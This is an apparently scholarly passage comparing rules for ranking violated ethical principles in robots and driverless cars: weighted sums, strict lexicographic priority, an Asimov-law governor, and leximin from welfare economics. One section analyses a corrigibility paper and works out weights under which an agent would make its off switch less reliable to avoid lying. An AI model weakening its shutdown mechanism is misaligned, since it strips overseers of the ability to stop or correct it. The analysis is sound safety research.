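Degrees of violation cause a similar problem. If a driverless car must give strict priority to its safety distance over staying in its lane, keeping a millimetre more distance justifies leaving the lane by a metre. The weight on distance must therefore make that millimetre count for more than the metre. The same must hold for a tenth of a millimetre, a hundredth and so on, and no finite weight is large enough for all of these. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that weights equivalent to strict priority exist only under special assumptions, for example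 when the objectives are linear or have yes-or-no values.

Their solution is to round each violation to a limited number of levels and pack the levels into a single binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With three rules and four levels each, for example, the score could be 16a + 4b + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The two lower rules can add at most 15, so they can never outweigh one level of the highest rule. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise this number. However, the planner ignores any difference too small to change a violation's level.

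### Weighted violations in planning

Roboticists were already using weighted sums of this kind when Dennis and colleagues published their aircraft agent. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) expresses a robot's rules in linear temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "always stay in the lane" and "eventually reach the destination". Each rule has a reward, and the planner looks for the path with the largest total reward for the rules it satisfies, which is equivalent to minimising the total weight of the violated rules. Tůmová and colleagues point out that if each rule's reward is double that of the next less important rule, satisfying a rule always matters more than satisfying all the less important ones together.

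Checking every combination of n rules separately could take up to 2ⁿ runs of a model checker. Tůmová and colleagues instead build a single automaton that tracks all the rules and their rewards. They combine it with a model of the robot and its surroundings, and search the result once with a modified model-checking algorithm.

Under this scheme, a path either satisfies a rule or does not. A car that leaves its lane for one second has broken "always stay in the lane" for the whole journey, so it gains no reward by returning. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) avoids this by penalizing violations at each time step. In its example, a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot shares two rooms with a person. At every step the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms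 clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people. A penalty t steps in the future is multiplied by 0.99ᵗ, which keeps the total finite.

Three scenarios show how the robot uses these numbers:

- **A puddle.** Vacuuming the puddle would damage the robot, at a cost of 200. The puddle dries up in three steps, so waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 3. The robot waits.
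- **Broken glass.** At each step there is a probability of 0.125 that the person changes rooms and steps on the glass. Leaving it for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
- **Broken glass and a phone call.** The robot can now warn the person, who has a probability of 0.8 of still being on the phone when it arrives. The warning has an expected cost of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total is 103.96, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

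The last decision depends on the discount factor of 0.99, which Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced to keep total costs finite. At 0.995, leaving the glass forever would cost 200 and the warning about 4, so the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Without discounting, the cost of leaving the glass would grow without limit, as would the cost of any minor violation that could continue indefinitely. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable.

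The discount factor also determines which priorities are strict. Suspending the three lesser norms at every step forever would add up to a weight of 100 × (1 + 5 + 200) = 20,600, less than the 40,000 for one immediate and certain injury. But permanently suspending just the norm against interrupting people would add up to 500, more than the weight of damaging the robot once. Kasenberg and Scheutz first describe a mixed rule that compares priorities first and uses weights only among norms of equal priority, but their implementation uses weights alone.

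Later work still uses the total weight of violations but applies it in different settings. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) adds a hard constraint to the kind of problem Tůmová and colleagues studied, so the weights rank only the plans that satisfy the constraint. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, consider agents whose beliefs may be incomplete or wrong. Their agent minimises the total weight of the norms it violates, which they describe as "a sort of utilitarian perspective". The best decision given the agent's beliefs can differ from the best decision given the facts, and Engesser and Ciabattoni identify conditions under which the two coincide. A program can then translate the choice into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy every hard condition and minimise the total weight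 of the soft conditions it leaves unsatisfied.

Halder and colleagues say that weighting is still the most common way to set priorities in motion planning for vehicles. They object that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios, that people easily misinterpret them, and that tuning them takes a lot of effort. Weighting is difficult partly because different rules produce costs on different numerical scales. The driving planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) normalises the costs before combining them, which makes them comparable in size, but somebody still has to decide how much each rule should matter.

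Some researchers order the rules directly instead. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driverless cars, sorts driving rules into groups and ranks the groups. Its algorithm swaps groups in the ranking to match human preferences between sample trajectories as closely as possible. Users can also change the order for a particular vehicle. For an ambulance on duty, they can rank progress above the rules of the road, so that the ambulance may briefly drive against traffic.

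## Strict priority of one principle over the next

The strict priority rule, also known as the lexicographic rule, ranks the principles by importance, with no two sharing a rank. To compare two plans, the machine finds the highest-ranked principle that one plan violates and the other respects. The plan that respects it is better, regardless of which lower-ranked principles either plan violates. Two plans tie only if they violate exactly the same principles.

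Rank-by-rank counting gives the same results when every principle has its own rank, so strict priority also selects the road in the low-fuel case.

The rule also works for principles that plans can satisfy to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* defines it for bundles of two goods. Bundle A is better than bundle B if A contains more of good 1, or the same amount of good 1 and more of good 2. No amount of good 2 makes up for having less of good 1.

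### The case for a strict order

Strict priority only requires a designer to rank the principles. A designer who puts people before infrastructure doesn't have to decide how many damaged power lines are as bad as one injury, as they would with a weighted sum.

The rule also stops the machine from violating the highest principle whenever some plan respects it, however many lesser principles that plan violates.

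A single principle explains each comparison between two plans. In the low-fuel case, the reason to avoid the field with people is that a collision with people ranks as the most serious violation, regardless of how many other violations occur. Explaining a choice among several plans may take more than one principle, because different principles can rule out different plans.

However, when principles can be violated to different degrees, strict priority lets a tiny difference on the highest principle override a huge difference on all the others. A tiny risk of violating the highest principle can have the same effect.

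Strict priority between graded principles also cannot be reduced to a score in ordinary numbers, such as a weighted sum. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents a lexicographic preference over two goods that can come in any amount. Suppose one did. For each amount of good 1, the bundle with two units of good 2 would score higher than the bundle with one unit, leaving a gap between the scores. Gaps for different amounts of good 1 could not overlap, because any bundle with more of good 1 scores higher. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible amounts of good 1 than there are fractions, so the function cannot exist. A finite list of yes-or-no principles avoids the problem because it allows only finitely many violation sets.

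### Rawls's priority of liberty

The best-known philosophical use of strict priority is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's first principle of justice gives everyone equal basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged. The first principle has "lexical" priority over the second, so a society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, never to make people richer.

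Rawls defends a strict order partly because it removes the need to weigh principles against each other. People who have several principles and no rule for weighing them can agree on every principle and still disagree about every hard case. His other reasons support putting liberty first. He imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, and argues that they would not gamble with their religious or moral convictions for a higher income, since they might belong to a minority. He also argues that extra wealth matters less, compared with liberty, as a society becomes richer, and that equal citizenship supports self-respect.

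The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that Rawls had not shown why rational people would always refuse to give up some liberty for a large material gain. Rawls later revised his argument. Even if the revised argument succeeds, it supports only the priority of liberty. An aircraft designer would need a different argument for ranking infrastructure above the aircraft itself, and another for each further step in the order.

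Rawls also holds that a principle can take strict priority only if its demands are limited and people can meet them, because otherwise the later principles never apply. "Maximise total welfare" would fail this test. For a machine, "do not collide with people" passes because several plans may satisfy it fully, but "keep people as far from danger as possible" fails because two plans will almost never do equally well.

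### A governor that follows Asimov's laws

In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built a robot governor that uses strict priority and described it in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. Its principles are the three laws from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless this conflicts with the law on harm. It must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and do not defend them as a sound ethical code.

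The governor chooses between tasks, which in the experiments are places for the robot to walk to. About once a second it simulates each task and measures how close the human would come to danger, how close the robot would come to the place it was ordered to reach, and how close the robot would come to danger. It compares tasks by these measures in that order.

Each measure has a threshold. In the main experiments, a human who stays more than 1.5 metres from danger is safe enough. If two tasks both meet this threshold, they tie on human safety and the choice depends on obedience. If either task brings the human closer than 1.5 metres, the task with the greater distance ranks higher. The inequalities in the paper's formal definition are reversed, but its explanation and experiments make the intended direction clear.

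The thresholds limit the demands of human safety, as Rawls required for a first principle. Without them, the governor would choose whichever task kept the human even a millimetre further from danger, and orders would hardly ever affect its choice. Strict priority avoids exchange rates between principles, but with thresholds somebody still has to decide how much distance is enough.

The governor in effect treats every distance above 1.5 metres as 1.5 metres, which keeps the ranking consistent. A rule that ignored small differences could make the ranking circular. Suppose the governor ignored differences in human safety of less than 0.15 metres, and tasks A, B and C kept the human 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 metres from danger. If A obeyed the order best and C worst, A would beat B and B would beat C on obedience, but C would beat A on human safety.

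Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on a small humanoid robot, with a second robot playing the human. The arena contained one dangerous object and one safe object.

- **No order.** The robot's own goal was the dangerous object. It went to the safe one.
- **An order.** The human ordered the robot to the dangerous object, and it went.
- **A rescue.** The human walked towards the dangerous object. The robot compared the two objects and three points on the human's path. Only two of the five tasks kept the human far enough from danger. Both put the robot at risk, and it chose the one that kept it further away.
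- **A rescue against orders.** The human walked towards the dangerous object after ordering the robot to go there too. The robot intercepted the human first and then obeyed.

An earlier version of the governor combined its measures into one score. Bremner and colleagues dropped the score because such decisions were harder for people to understand and for a model checker to search. The new governor records each comparison, so an investigator can see which law determined its result.

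### How the governor differs from a filter

A filter would discard every task that breaks the law on harm and apply the other laws to the rest. If at least one task keeps the human safe, the filter and the governor make the same choice. They differ when no task keeps the human safe. Suppose one task leaves the human 0.9 metres from danger and another leaves the human 0.4 metres away, and the human has ordered the second.

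| Design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Filter | None, because both tasks break the law on harm |
| Strict priority with yes-or-no principles | 0.4 metres, because the tasks tie on harm and obedience decides |
| The governor | 0.9 metres, because it compares distances below the threshold |

The middle row shows that strict priority alone does not make the machine choose the lesser harm. If the label records only whether a plan violates the highest principle, and every plan violates it, that principle no longer affects the choice. The governor does better because it also measures how badly each task breaks the law.

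A filter also evaluates only the tasks that the robot's ordinary software proposes. That software may never propose stepping into someone's path, but Asimov's law forbids harm through inaction. So when every proposed task leaves the human too close to danger, the governor uses a planner to generate new ones.

According to Dennis and Fisher's summary, if the robot selected a task that broke the law on self-protection, every other task broke one of the two higher laws. The rescue trial is an exception. The robot chose a task that put it at risk, even though another task also kept the human safe and broke no order, because the other task was riskier for the robot.

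Ranking the laws does not resolve conflicts within a single law. Bremner and colleagues mention the case where two people are in danger and the robot can save only one.

### The first principle as dictator

If we treat principles as voters, strict priority is a serial dictatorship. The highest principle decides every comparison unless it ranks the two options equally, in which case the next principle decides, and so on. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) describes a dictator as an individual whose strict preference the group always copies, whatever the others prefer. Arrow's theorem states that a voting method satisfying certain other conditions must have a dictator.

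This definition does not cover pairs between which the dictator is indifferent. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow’s Theorem*, construct dictatorial methods that are not even transitive. A serial dictatorship passes the dictator's ties to the next voter. Yes-or-no principles produce many ties, so the lower principles can have considerable influence, as they do when the aircraft chooses between the road and the power lines.

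Dictatorship among people is objectionable because a method that always sides with one person can ignore everyone else's interests. Principles have no interests of their own, so overriding the 500-foot rule in every emergency is not unfair to the rule. A permanent order of principles can also have a good justification, such as the view that injury is worse than property damage, whereas it is hard to justify permanently ranking one citizen's preferences above another's.

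This defence fails when the principles stand for different people. If a driverless car has separate principles for protecting passengers and pedestrians, ranking one strictly above the other puts one group in the dictator's position. The people affected may also disagree about the order, and choosing it is then an ordinary problem of collective choice among people.

Giving some people's preferences priority over others' can be reasonable when it reflects trust. In *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, Velázquez-Quesada (2017) considers friends who announce their preferences about films. Each friend then revises their own by giving priority to the people they find most reliable. No one dictates to the group, because each friend may rank the others differently.

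### Conditions that single out the rule

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published axioms for lexicographic preference in 1975. The central idea is noncompensation: a comparison depends only on which criteria favour each option, and not on how strongly they do so. The argument is easiest to follow with two criteria and four conditions:

1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. It satisfies noncompensation.
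3. An option that is better on one criterion and no worse on the other is better overall.
4. At least one criterion has three or more levels.

If options tied whenever the two criteria disagreed, (2,0) would tie with (0,1), and (0,1) would tie with (1,0), where higher numbers are better. By transitivity, (2,0) would then tie with (1,0), but the third condition makes (2,0) better. A disagreement therefore cannot produce a tie. One criterion must take priority, and by noncompensation it does so in every disagreement. The result extends to more than two criteria if each has at least three levels.

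The proof relies on an intermediate level of violation, which yes-or-no principles lack. If plans simply violate or respect each principle, the counting rule satisfies the first three conditions and still allows ties between single violations, so these conditions give no reason to prefer strict priority to counting. When violations have degrees, a designer who accepts the same three conditions can no longer treat two principles as equally important.

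In 2002, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens proved in *Operators and laws for combining preference relations* that the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preference relations that satisfies conditions based on Arrow's. Their version does not require every relation to be ranked against every other. When the rule is applied to principles, one plan is at least as good as another if, for every principle that counts against it, a higher-ranked principle strictly favours it. Velázquez-Quesada proves that this agrees with the usual tie-breaking procedure when the order of priority is complete and strict. If no principle outranks another, a plan must do at least as well as the other on every principle to count as at least as good. Van Benthem and Grossi identify this comparison by inclusion as one component of the lexicographic ordering in *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*.

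*Priority Product Update as Social Choice* (2007) gives a closely related theorem for two orderings. Each ordering can rank one option above the other, rank it below, be indifferent, or leave the two unranked. Five conditions allow only strict priority:

- **Permutation invariance.** Relabelling the options does not change the result.
- **Locality.** The result for two options depends only on how the orderings compare those two.
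- **Abstentions.** If one ordering is indifferent, the other decides.
- **Closed agenda.** The result is always the verdict of one of the orderings.
- **Overruling.** If one ordering prevails in one disagreement, it prevails in all of them.

Permutation invariance and locality reduce the problem to a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of verdicts. Closed agenda fills the entries where the orderings agree, and the abstentions condition fills those where one is indifferent. The remaining six entries are disagreements. Closed agenda requires one ordering to prevail in each, and overruling requires it to be the same one every time. The note concedes that overruling "goes against the spirit of democracy".

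For two yes-or-no principles, overruling adds nothing, because the only possible disagreement is between a plan that violates one principle and a plan that violates the other, and relabelling the plans covers the reverse case. Closed agenda is the important condition because it forbids a tie, so a designer who thinks the two violations are equally bad would reject it.

Girard's (2008) *Modal logic for belief and preference change* restates the laws that Andréka and colleagues proved, including that giving an ordering priority over a copy of itself changes nothing. Writing the same principle twice therefore has no effect under strict priority, whereas it doubles the principle's influence under the counting rule. Splitting a principle into parts can still matter, because the designer has to rank the parts. This can change the order of two plans that both violate the original principle, but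 not the order of a plan that violates it and one that respects it.

### Priority through weights in corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies strict priority to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, in order of importance: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, and the gaps between the weights are meant to enforce the order.

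The first theorem concerns a game with one round. The assistant can act without approval, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If the value of the task lies between −B and B, the weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy always waits for approval, tells only the truth, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The conditions follow the same logic as doubling the weights for yes-or-no principles. For example, a lie lowers U₃ from 1 to −1, which reduces the weighted total by 2α₃, more than the agent could gain from the two lower-ranked objectives. Irreversible effects vary in degree, so the last condition works only if c_min is the smallest penalty that can occur.

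None of the three conditions guarantees the off switch priority over the objectives below it. This does not affect the theorem, because U₂ is always 0 as the paper defines it. The definition counts the switch as working if pressing it leads to a shutdown state, but it also counts every state that follows pressing the switch as a shutdown state. If U₂ could vary, the agent might disable the switch to serve a lower objective. For example, with B = 1 and c_min = −0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. Halving the chance that the switch works would lower the weighted total by 11.5 and a lie would lower it by 44, so the agent would make the switch less reliable to avoid lying.

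Deference can also lead to bad results, since the human may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. Nayebi guarantees a benefit only under further assumptions, including that the overseer shuts the assistant down whenever its action looks worse than stopping.

Another theorem covers several rounds, in which the assistant can create further agents that inherit its objectives. It allows for errors in learning and planning, and bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. However, it holds only for an agent that discounts the future heavily. The safety margin for irreversible effects, which is at most α₄, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights, where γ is the discount factor. That total is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below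 1/9. Increasing the weights does not raise this limit, because the total grows with them. By comparison, Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot used a discount factor of 0.99.

The bound also weakens quickly. It multiplies the errors by a sum of powers of 1/γ, which exceeds 400 million after ten rounds if γ is below 1/9, so the guarantee is informative only for very short interactions or extremely small errors.

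Neither theorem applies if an attacker rewrites the agent's objectives. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether the agent stops being corrigible within a fixed number of steps.

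## Leximin and what it shares with ranking by gravity

Like strict priority, leximin, a rule from welfare economics, works down a list and stops at the first difference between the options. Strict priority always starts with the same principle, but leximin starts with whoever is worst off, who may be a different person under each option. If severity ranks replace people's welfare, leximin becomes rank-by-rank counting.

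### From maximin to leximin

*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three people must choose one of three options. The table lists each person's welfare under each option.

| Option | Worst-off person | Second worst-off | Best-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| y | 1 | 40 | 60 | 101 |
| z | 2 | 20 | 30 | 52 |

Maximin compares options only by the welfare of the worst-off person. It ranks z first and x and y equal second. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It ranks z first, y second and x third. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would choose y.

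Suppose the three people rank in the same order, from worst off to best off, under x and y. Moving from x to y then helps two of them and harms nobody, yet maximin is indifferent between x and y. Sen points out in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* that maximin can violate even the Pareto principle and that leximin does not.

Both rules grew out of Rawls's difference principle, the part of his second principle of justice that concerns the least advantaged. Inequalities should ideally "maximize" their position, as *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits Rawls with drawing economists' attention to maximin. Sen traces the lexicographic version, leximin, to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and his own *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Economists usually apply leximin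 to welfare, whereas Rawls was concerned with goods such as income and opportunity. Researchers have since used it to select citizens' assemblies and allocate unused classrooms, among other applications listed in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025).

The moral case for leximin is easiest to see with two people who prefer different options, one of whom is worse off than the other under both. Choosing the option the worse-off person prefers reduces inequality, and that person arguably has the stronger claim because they have less. Rawls also argues that people who did not know which position they would occupy would want the worst position to be as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people with an equal chance of being anyone in society should want the highest average welfare.

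### The axioms that lead to leximin

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies three conditions, which Bosmans and Ooghe list as anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity:

- **Anonymity.** Exchanging people's levels of welfare does not change how the options rank.
- **Strong Pareto.** An option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody ranks higher.
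- **Hammond equity.** Suppose two people disagree about two options, everyone else is equally well off under both, and one of the two is worse off than the other either way. The option that this person prefers is then at least as good.

Hammond equity does not depend on the size of gains and losses. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) compares it with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from a better-off person to a worse-off one only if the total stays the same. Pigou–Dalton ranks (2, 99) above (1, 100). Hammond equity also ranks (2, 3) at least as good as (1, 100), although the total falls from 101 to 5.

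Sen's proof for two people shows how these conditions work together. For example, the options (4, 5) and (1, 100) can be compared through a third option, (2, 3). Hammond equity makes (2, 3) at least as good as (1, 100), and strong Pareto makes (4, 5) better than (2, 3), so (4, 5) is better than (1, 100) by transitivity. The same argument works whenever the worst-off person has more under one option than under the other. If the worst-off have the same amount under both, strong Pareto and anonymity determine the ranking.

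Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that if a rule treats two people equitably whenever everyone else is indifferent, then under certain conditions it is equitable in the same sense in every choice, including those that affect larger groups. Suppose three people have 1, 50 and 100. Under Hammond equity, the outcome is at least as good if the third person drops to 90 so that the first can rise to 2. The same is true if the second person then drops to 10 so that the first can rise to 3. So (3, 10, 90) must be at least as good as (1, 50, 100), although the first person has gained 2 and the others have lost 50 between them.

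Leximin can favor the worst-off person even when everyone else's interests point the other way, which Sen calls a "rather disagreeable feature." He asks whether one person's interests should prevail in a community of a billion, even if siding with the worse-off of two people may seem reasonable. He also notes that leximin, like utilitarianism, ignores what people deserve.

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, derived leximin without assuming that the worse-off person should prevail. They kept anonymity and strong Pareto, and added four conditions:

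- **Independence.** How two options compare depends only on people's welfare under those two.
- **Coordinality.** Only the order of welfare levels matters, so applying the same increasing function to everyone's numbers changes nothing.
- **Separability.** People who are indifferent between all the options do not affect the ranking.
- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, which works like leximin but starts with the best-off person.

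Consider the options (3, 5) and (1, 10), where the first person is worse off under both. Because only the order of the numbers matters, every conflict with this pattern must get the same verdict. If that verdict were a tie, (3, 5) and (2, 5) would both tie with (1, 10). By transitivity, they would then tie with each other, which violates strong Pareto. So either the better-off person always prevails, which leads to leximax, or the worse-off person always does, which leads to leximin. Minimal equity rules out leximax, which leaves leximin.

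### The information that leximin needs

Leximin requires welfare levels to be comparable between people, whereas utilitarianism requires gains and losses to be comparable between them. The following example, in which two people choose between P and Q, shows how rescaling their welfare affects each rule.

| Change to the numbers | P | Q | Higher total | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 5) | (1, 7) | P | P |
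| Square every number | (16, 25) | (1, 49) | Q | P |
| Add 10 to the first person's numbers | (14, 5) | (11, 7) | P | Q |

Squaring every number preserves the order of all the levels, so the leximin ranking stays the same, but the ranking by total reverses. Adding 10 to one person's numbers preserves every gain and loss, so P still ranks higher by total. But it changes who is worse off, so Q now ranks higher under leximin.

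D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that independence, strong Pareto and anonymity lead to utilitarianism if gains are comparable between people and levels are not. Utilitarianism also satisfies separability and minimal equity, so it differs from leximin only in the information it uses. If neither levels nor gains are comparable, Arrow's theorem applies, and any rule that satisfies independence and strong Pareto has a dictator. They describe leximin as a dictatorship too, but of a position instead of a named person, because the worst-off position decides unless the options tie there.

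### Rank-by-rank counting as leximin

Leximin can be applied to a machine's plans if principles take the place of people. A principle has the value 0 if the plan respects it and minus its severity rank if the plan violates it. Ranks start at 1, so a violated principle always has a lower value than a respected one. Sorting a plan's values from lowest to highest puts the gravest violations first and the zeros last.

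Leximin on these values is the same as counting rank by rank. The proof compares the sorted lists of two plans, p1 and p2. Both lists have one entry for each principle in the policy, so they are equally long.

1. Suppose the plans have the same number of violations at every rank. They then also have the same number of zeros, so their lists are identical and both rules report a tie.
2. Otherwise, let i be the highest rank at which the numbers differ, and suppose p1 has fewer violations there. The two lists agree on every entry below −i. They also agree on the next entries, which are −i in both lists until p1 runs out of violations at rank i. At the next position p2 still has −i, while p1 has a milder violation or a zero. Leximin therefore ranks p1 higher, and so does rank-by-rank counting.

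The table shows leximin applied to three policies. The first has two principles at rank 5 and one at rank 1. The second is from the low-fuel case, where every rank is different. The third is from the brake failure, but with every principle at rank 1.

| Policy | Plan | Sorted values | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some shared ranks | {5,1} | −5, −1, 0 | First |
| | {5,5} | −5, −5, 0 | Second |
| | {5,5,1} | −5, −5, −1 | Third |
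| All ranks different | Road {4,2} | −4, −2, 0, 0, 0 | First |
| | Power lines {4,3,2,1} | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 | Second |
| | People {5,2} | −5, −2, 0, 0, 0 | Third |
| All ranks equal | Straight on {1} | −1, 0, 0, 0 | First |
| | Turn left {1,1} | −1, −1, 0, 0 | Joint second |
| | Turn right {1,1} | −1, −1, 0, 0 | Joint second |

With some shared ranks, leximin orders the plans as the repaired version of the 2013 definition does.

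When the principles all have different ranks, leximin orders plans the same way as strict priority. Only one principle can produce the value −3, for example, so two lists first differ at the highest-ranked principle that one plan violates and the other respects. The lists for the road and the power lines first differ in the second position, where the road has −2 and the power lines have −3. The −3 comes from "do not collide with objects on ground", which also decides the comparison under strict priority.

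When the ranks are equal, every violation has the same value, so the plan with more zeros wins. This is the same as the counting rule, and it again sends the aircraft straight into the manned one.

Maximin on these values is the same as the worst-violation rule, because a plan's lowest value is minus the rank of its gravest violation. It ties the road and the power lines at −4, just as it tied options x and y in the three-person example.

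An engineer can also turn leximin into a single score. According to *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), no function that gives each option a number represents leximin in general. But a weighted sum of the sorted values approaches leximin if the weights are 1, α, α² and so on, and α shrinks towards zero. Hartman and colleagues (2023) note that such a sum can represent leximin exactly if the differences between possible values cannot be arbitrarily small. Severity ranks are whole numbers, so α = 1/10 is small enough for a policy with no rank above 9. The engineer can then write a plan's ranks as the digits of a number, with the gravest first and a zero for each principle the plan respects. The road scores 42000, the power lines 43210 and the field with people 52000, so the road ranks first because it has the lowest score.

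### The comparison that severity ranks make

Leximin needs levels that are comparable between people, and the severity scale similarly makes principles comparable. Changing the ranks from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 does not change the order of the plans, but changing the rank of one principle can. If the designer raises damage to critical infrastructure from 4 to 6, the road becomes {6,2} and the power lines {6,3,2,1}, while the field with people is still {5,2}, so the aircraft now lands in the field with people.

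An engineer who gives two principles the same rank judges violating one to be exactly as bad as violating the other. In Dennis and colleagues' intruder case, the turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule share rank 2, so breaking one alone is as bad as breaking the other alone. Breaking both is worse, but still better than colliding with an object on the ground, which has rank 3.

The engineer may not have meant this. People sometimes give two items the same number because they cannot choose, or because nobody has asked them to. *Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes indifference, where somebody regards two options as equally good, from incomparability, where they have expressed no preference. A shared rank could mean either, but leximin always treats it as indifference, so even the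 mildest extra violation can break the tie.

### Why the fairness argument does not carry over

Economists apply leximin to the welfare of people, who, unlike principles, can complain of unfair treatment. Sen similarly distinguishes between combining people's interests and combining their judgements about what is right. He considers leximin a reasonable proposal for interests, but not a sensible way to address conflicts between judgements. Ethical principles are more like judgements than interests, so his defence of leximin does not extend to them.

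The two uses of leximin can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 3. Plan A gives the first person a bruise, which leaves them at 9 and 3. Plan B destroys the second person's home, which leaves them at 10 and 1. Leximin on welfare selects plan A, because the worst-off person has 3 instead of 1. Now suppose a machine's policy ranks harm to people at 5 and damage to property at 3. Leximin on principles selects plan B, because its violation scores −3 and plan A's scores −5. The machine avoids the graver type of violation but leaves the worst-off person with less welfare than plan A would.

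The axioms don't help much either. Hammond equity applies only if one party is worse off than the other under both options. When two plans disagree about two yes-or-no principles, each plan violates a different one, so neither principle is worse off than the other under both plans, and the condition never applies. For yes-or-no principles, the counting rule therefore meets all three of Hammond's conditions, and it also meets the six in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem. If principles could be violated to different degrees, Hammond equity could apply, and a designer would have to decide whether it was reasonable to require it.

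Anonymity also guarantees less for principles than it does for people. Leximin ignores which principle has the value −5, but only a principle with rank 5 can have it. The rule can therefore satisfy anonymity even when the ranks favour some principles over others.

Minimal equity, by contrast, matters a great deal. Leximax starts with the highest values, which for plans are the zeros assigned to principles they do not violate. It therefore prefers the plan with fewer violations and compares gravity only when plans have the same number. In the brake failure, with the original ranks, going straight on leaves three principles at zero and each turn leaves two, so leximax selects going straight on and colliding with the manned aircraft.

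One argument for leximin applies in part to ranking by gravity. Sen concedes that leximin ignores how much each person gains or loses, but thinks this matters less if we have only a hazy idea of such differences. Severity ranks are similarly limited, since they show which violations are graver but not by how much. This is a reason not to add the ranks together, but not a reason to reject the counting rule, which doesn't use them. Preferring rank-by-rank counting to the counting rule requires a moral judgement about gravity.

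### Best-out, discrimin and leximin

Logicians use the same orderings to represent preferences. They list a person's goals, give each a priority, and derive a ranking of all the options from the list. Lang (2004), in *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, explains that priorities are useful when satisfying many lesser goals should not make up for violating an important one.

Lang describes three common ways of turning priorities into a ranking. Coste-Marquis and colleagues trace all three to Benferhat and colleagues, and two of them to other authors as well. Both papers give the most important goals the lowest numbers. With goals as principles and higher numbers for graver violations, the definitions are:

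- **Best-out.** This is the worst-violation rule, which compares only the gravest violation of each plan.
- **Discrimin.** Set aside every principle that both plans violate, then compare the gravest violation that remains on each side. The plan whose gravest remaining violation is milder, or which has none left, is better. If the two are equally grave, the plans are unranked. They tie only if they violate exactly the same principles.
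- **Leximin.** This is rank-by-rank counting.

Discrimin lies between best-out and leximin. An example from Coste-Marquis and colleagues has one important goal, g, and two lesser goals of equal priority, h and k. Four options violate {g, k}, {k}, {h, k} and {h} respectively.

| Ordering | Ranking of the four options |
|---|---|
| Best-out | {k}, {h} and {h, k} tie; {g, k} last |
| Discrimin | {k} and {h} above {h, k} but unranked against each other; {g, k} last |
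| Leximin | {k} and {h} tie; {h, k} third; {g, k} last |

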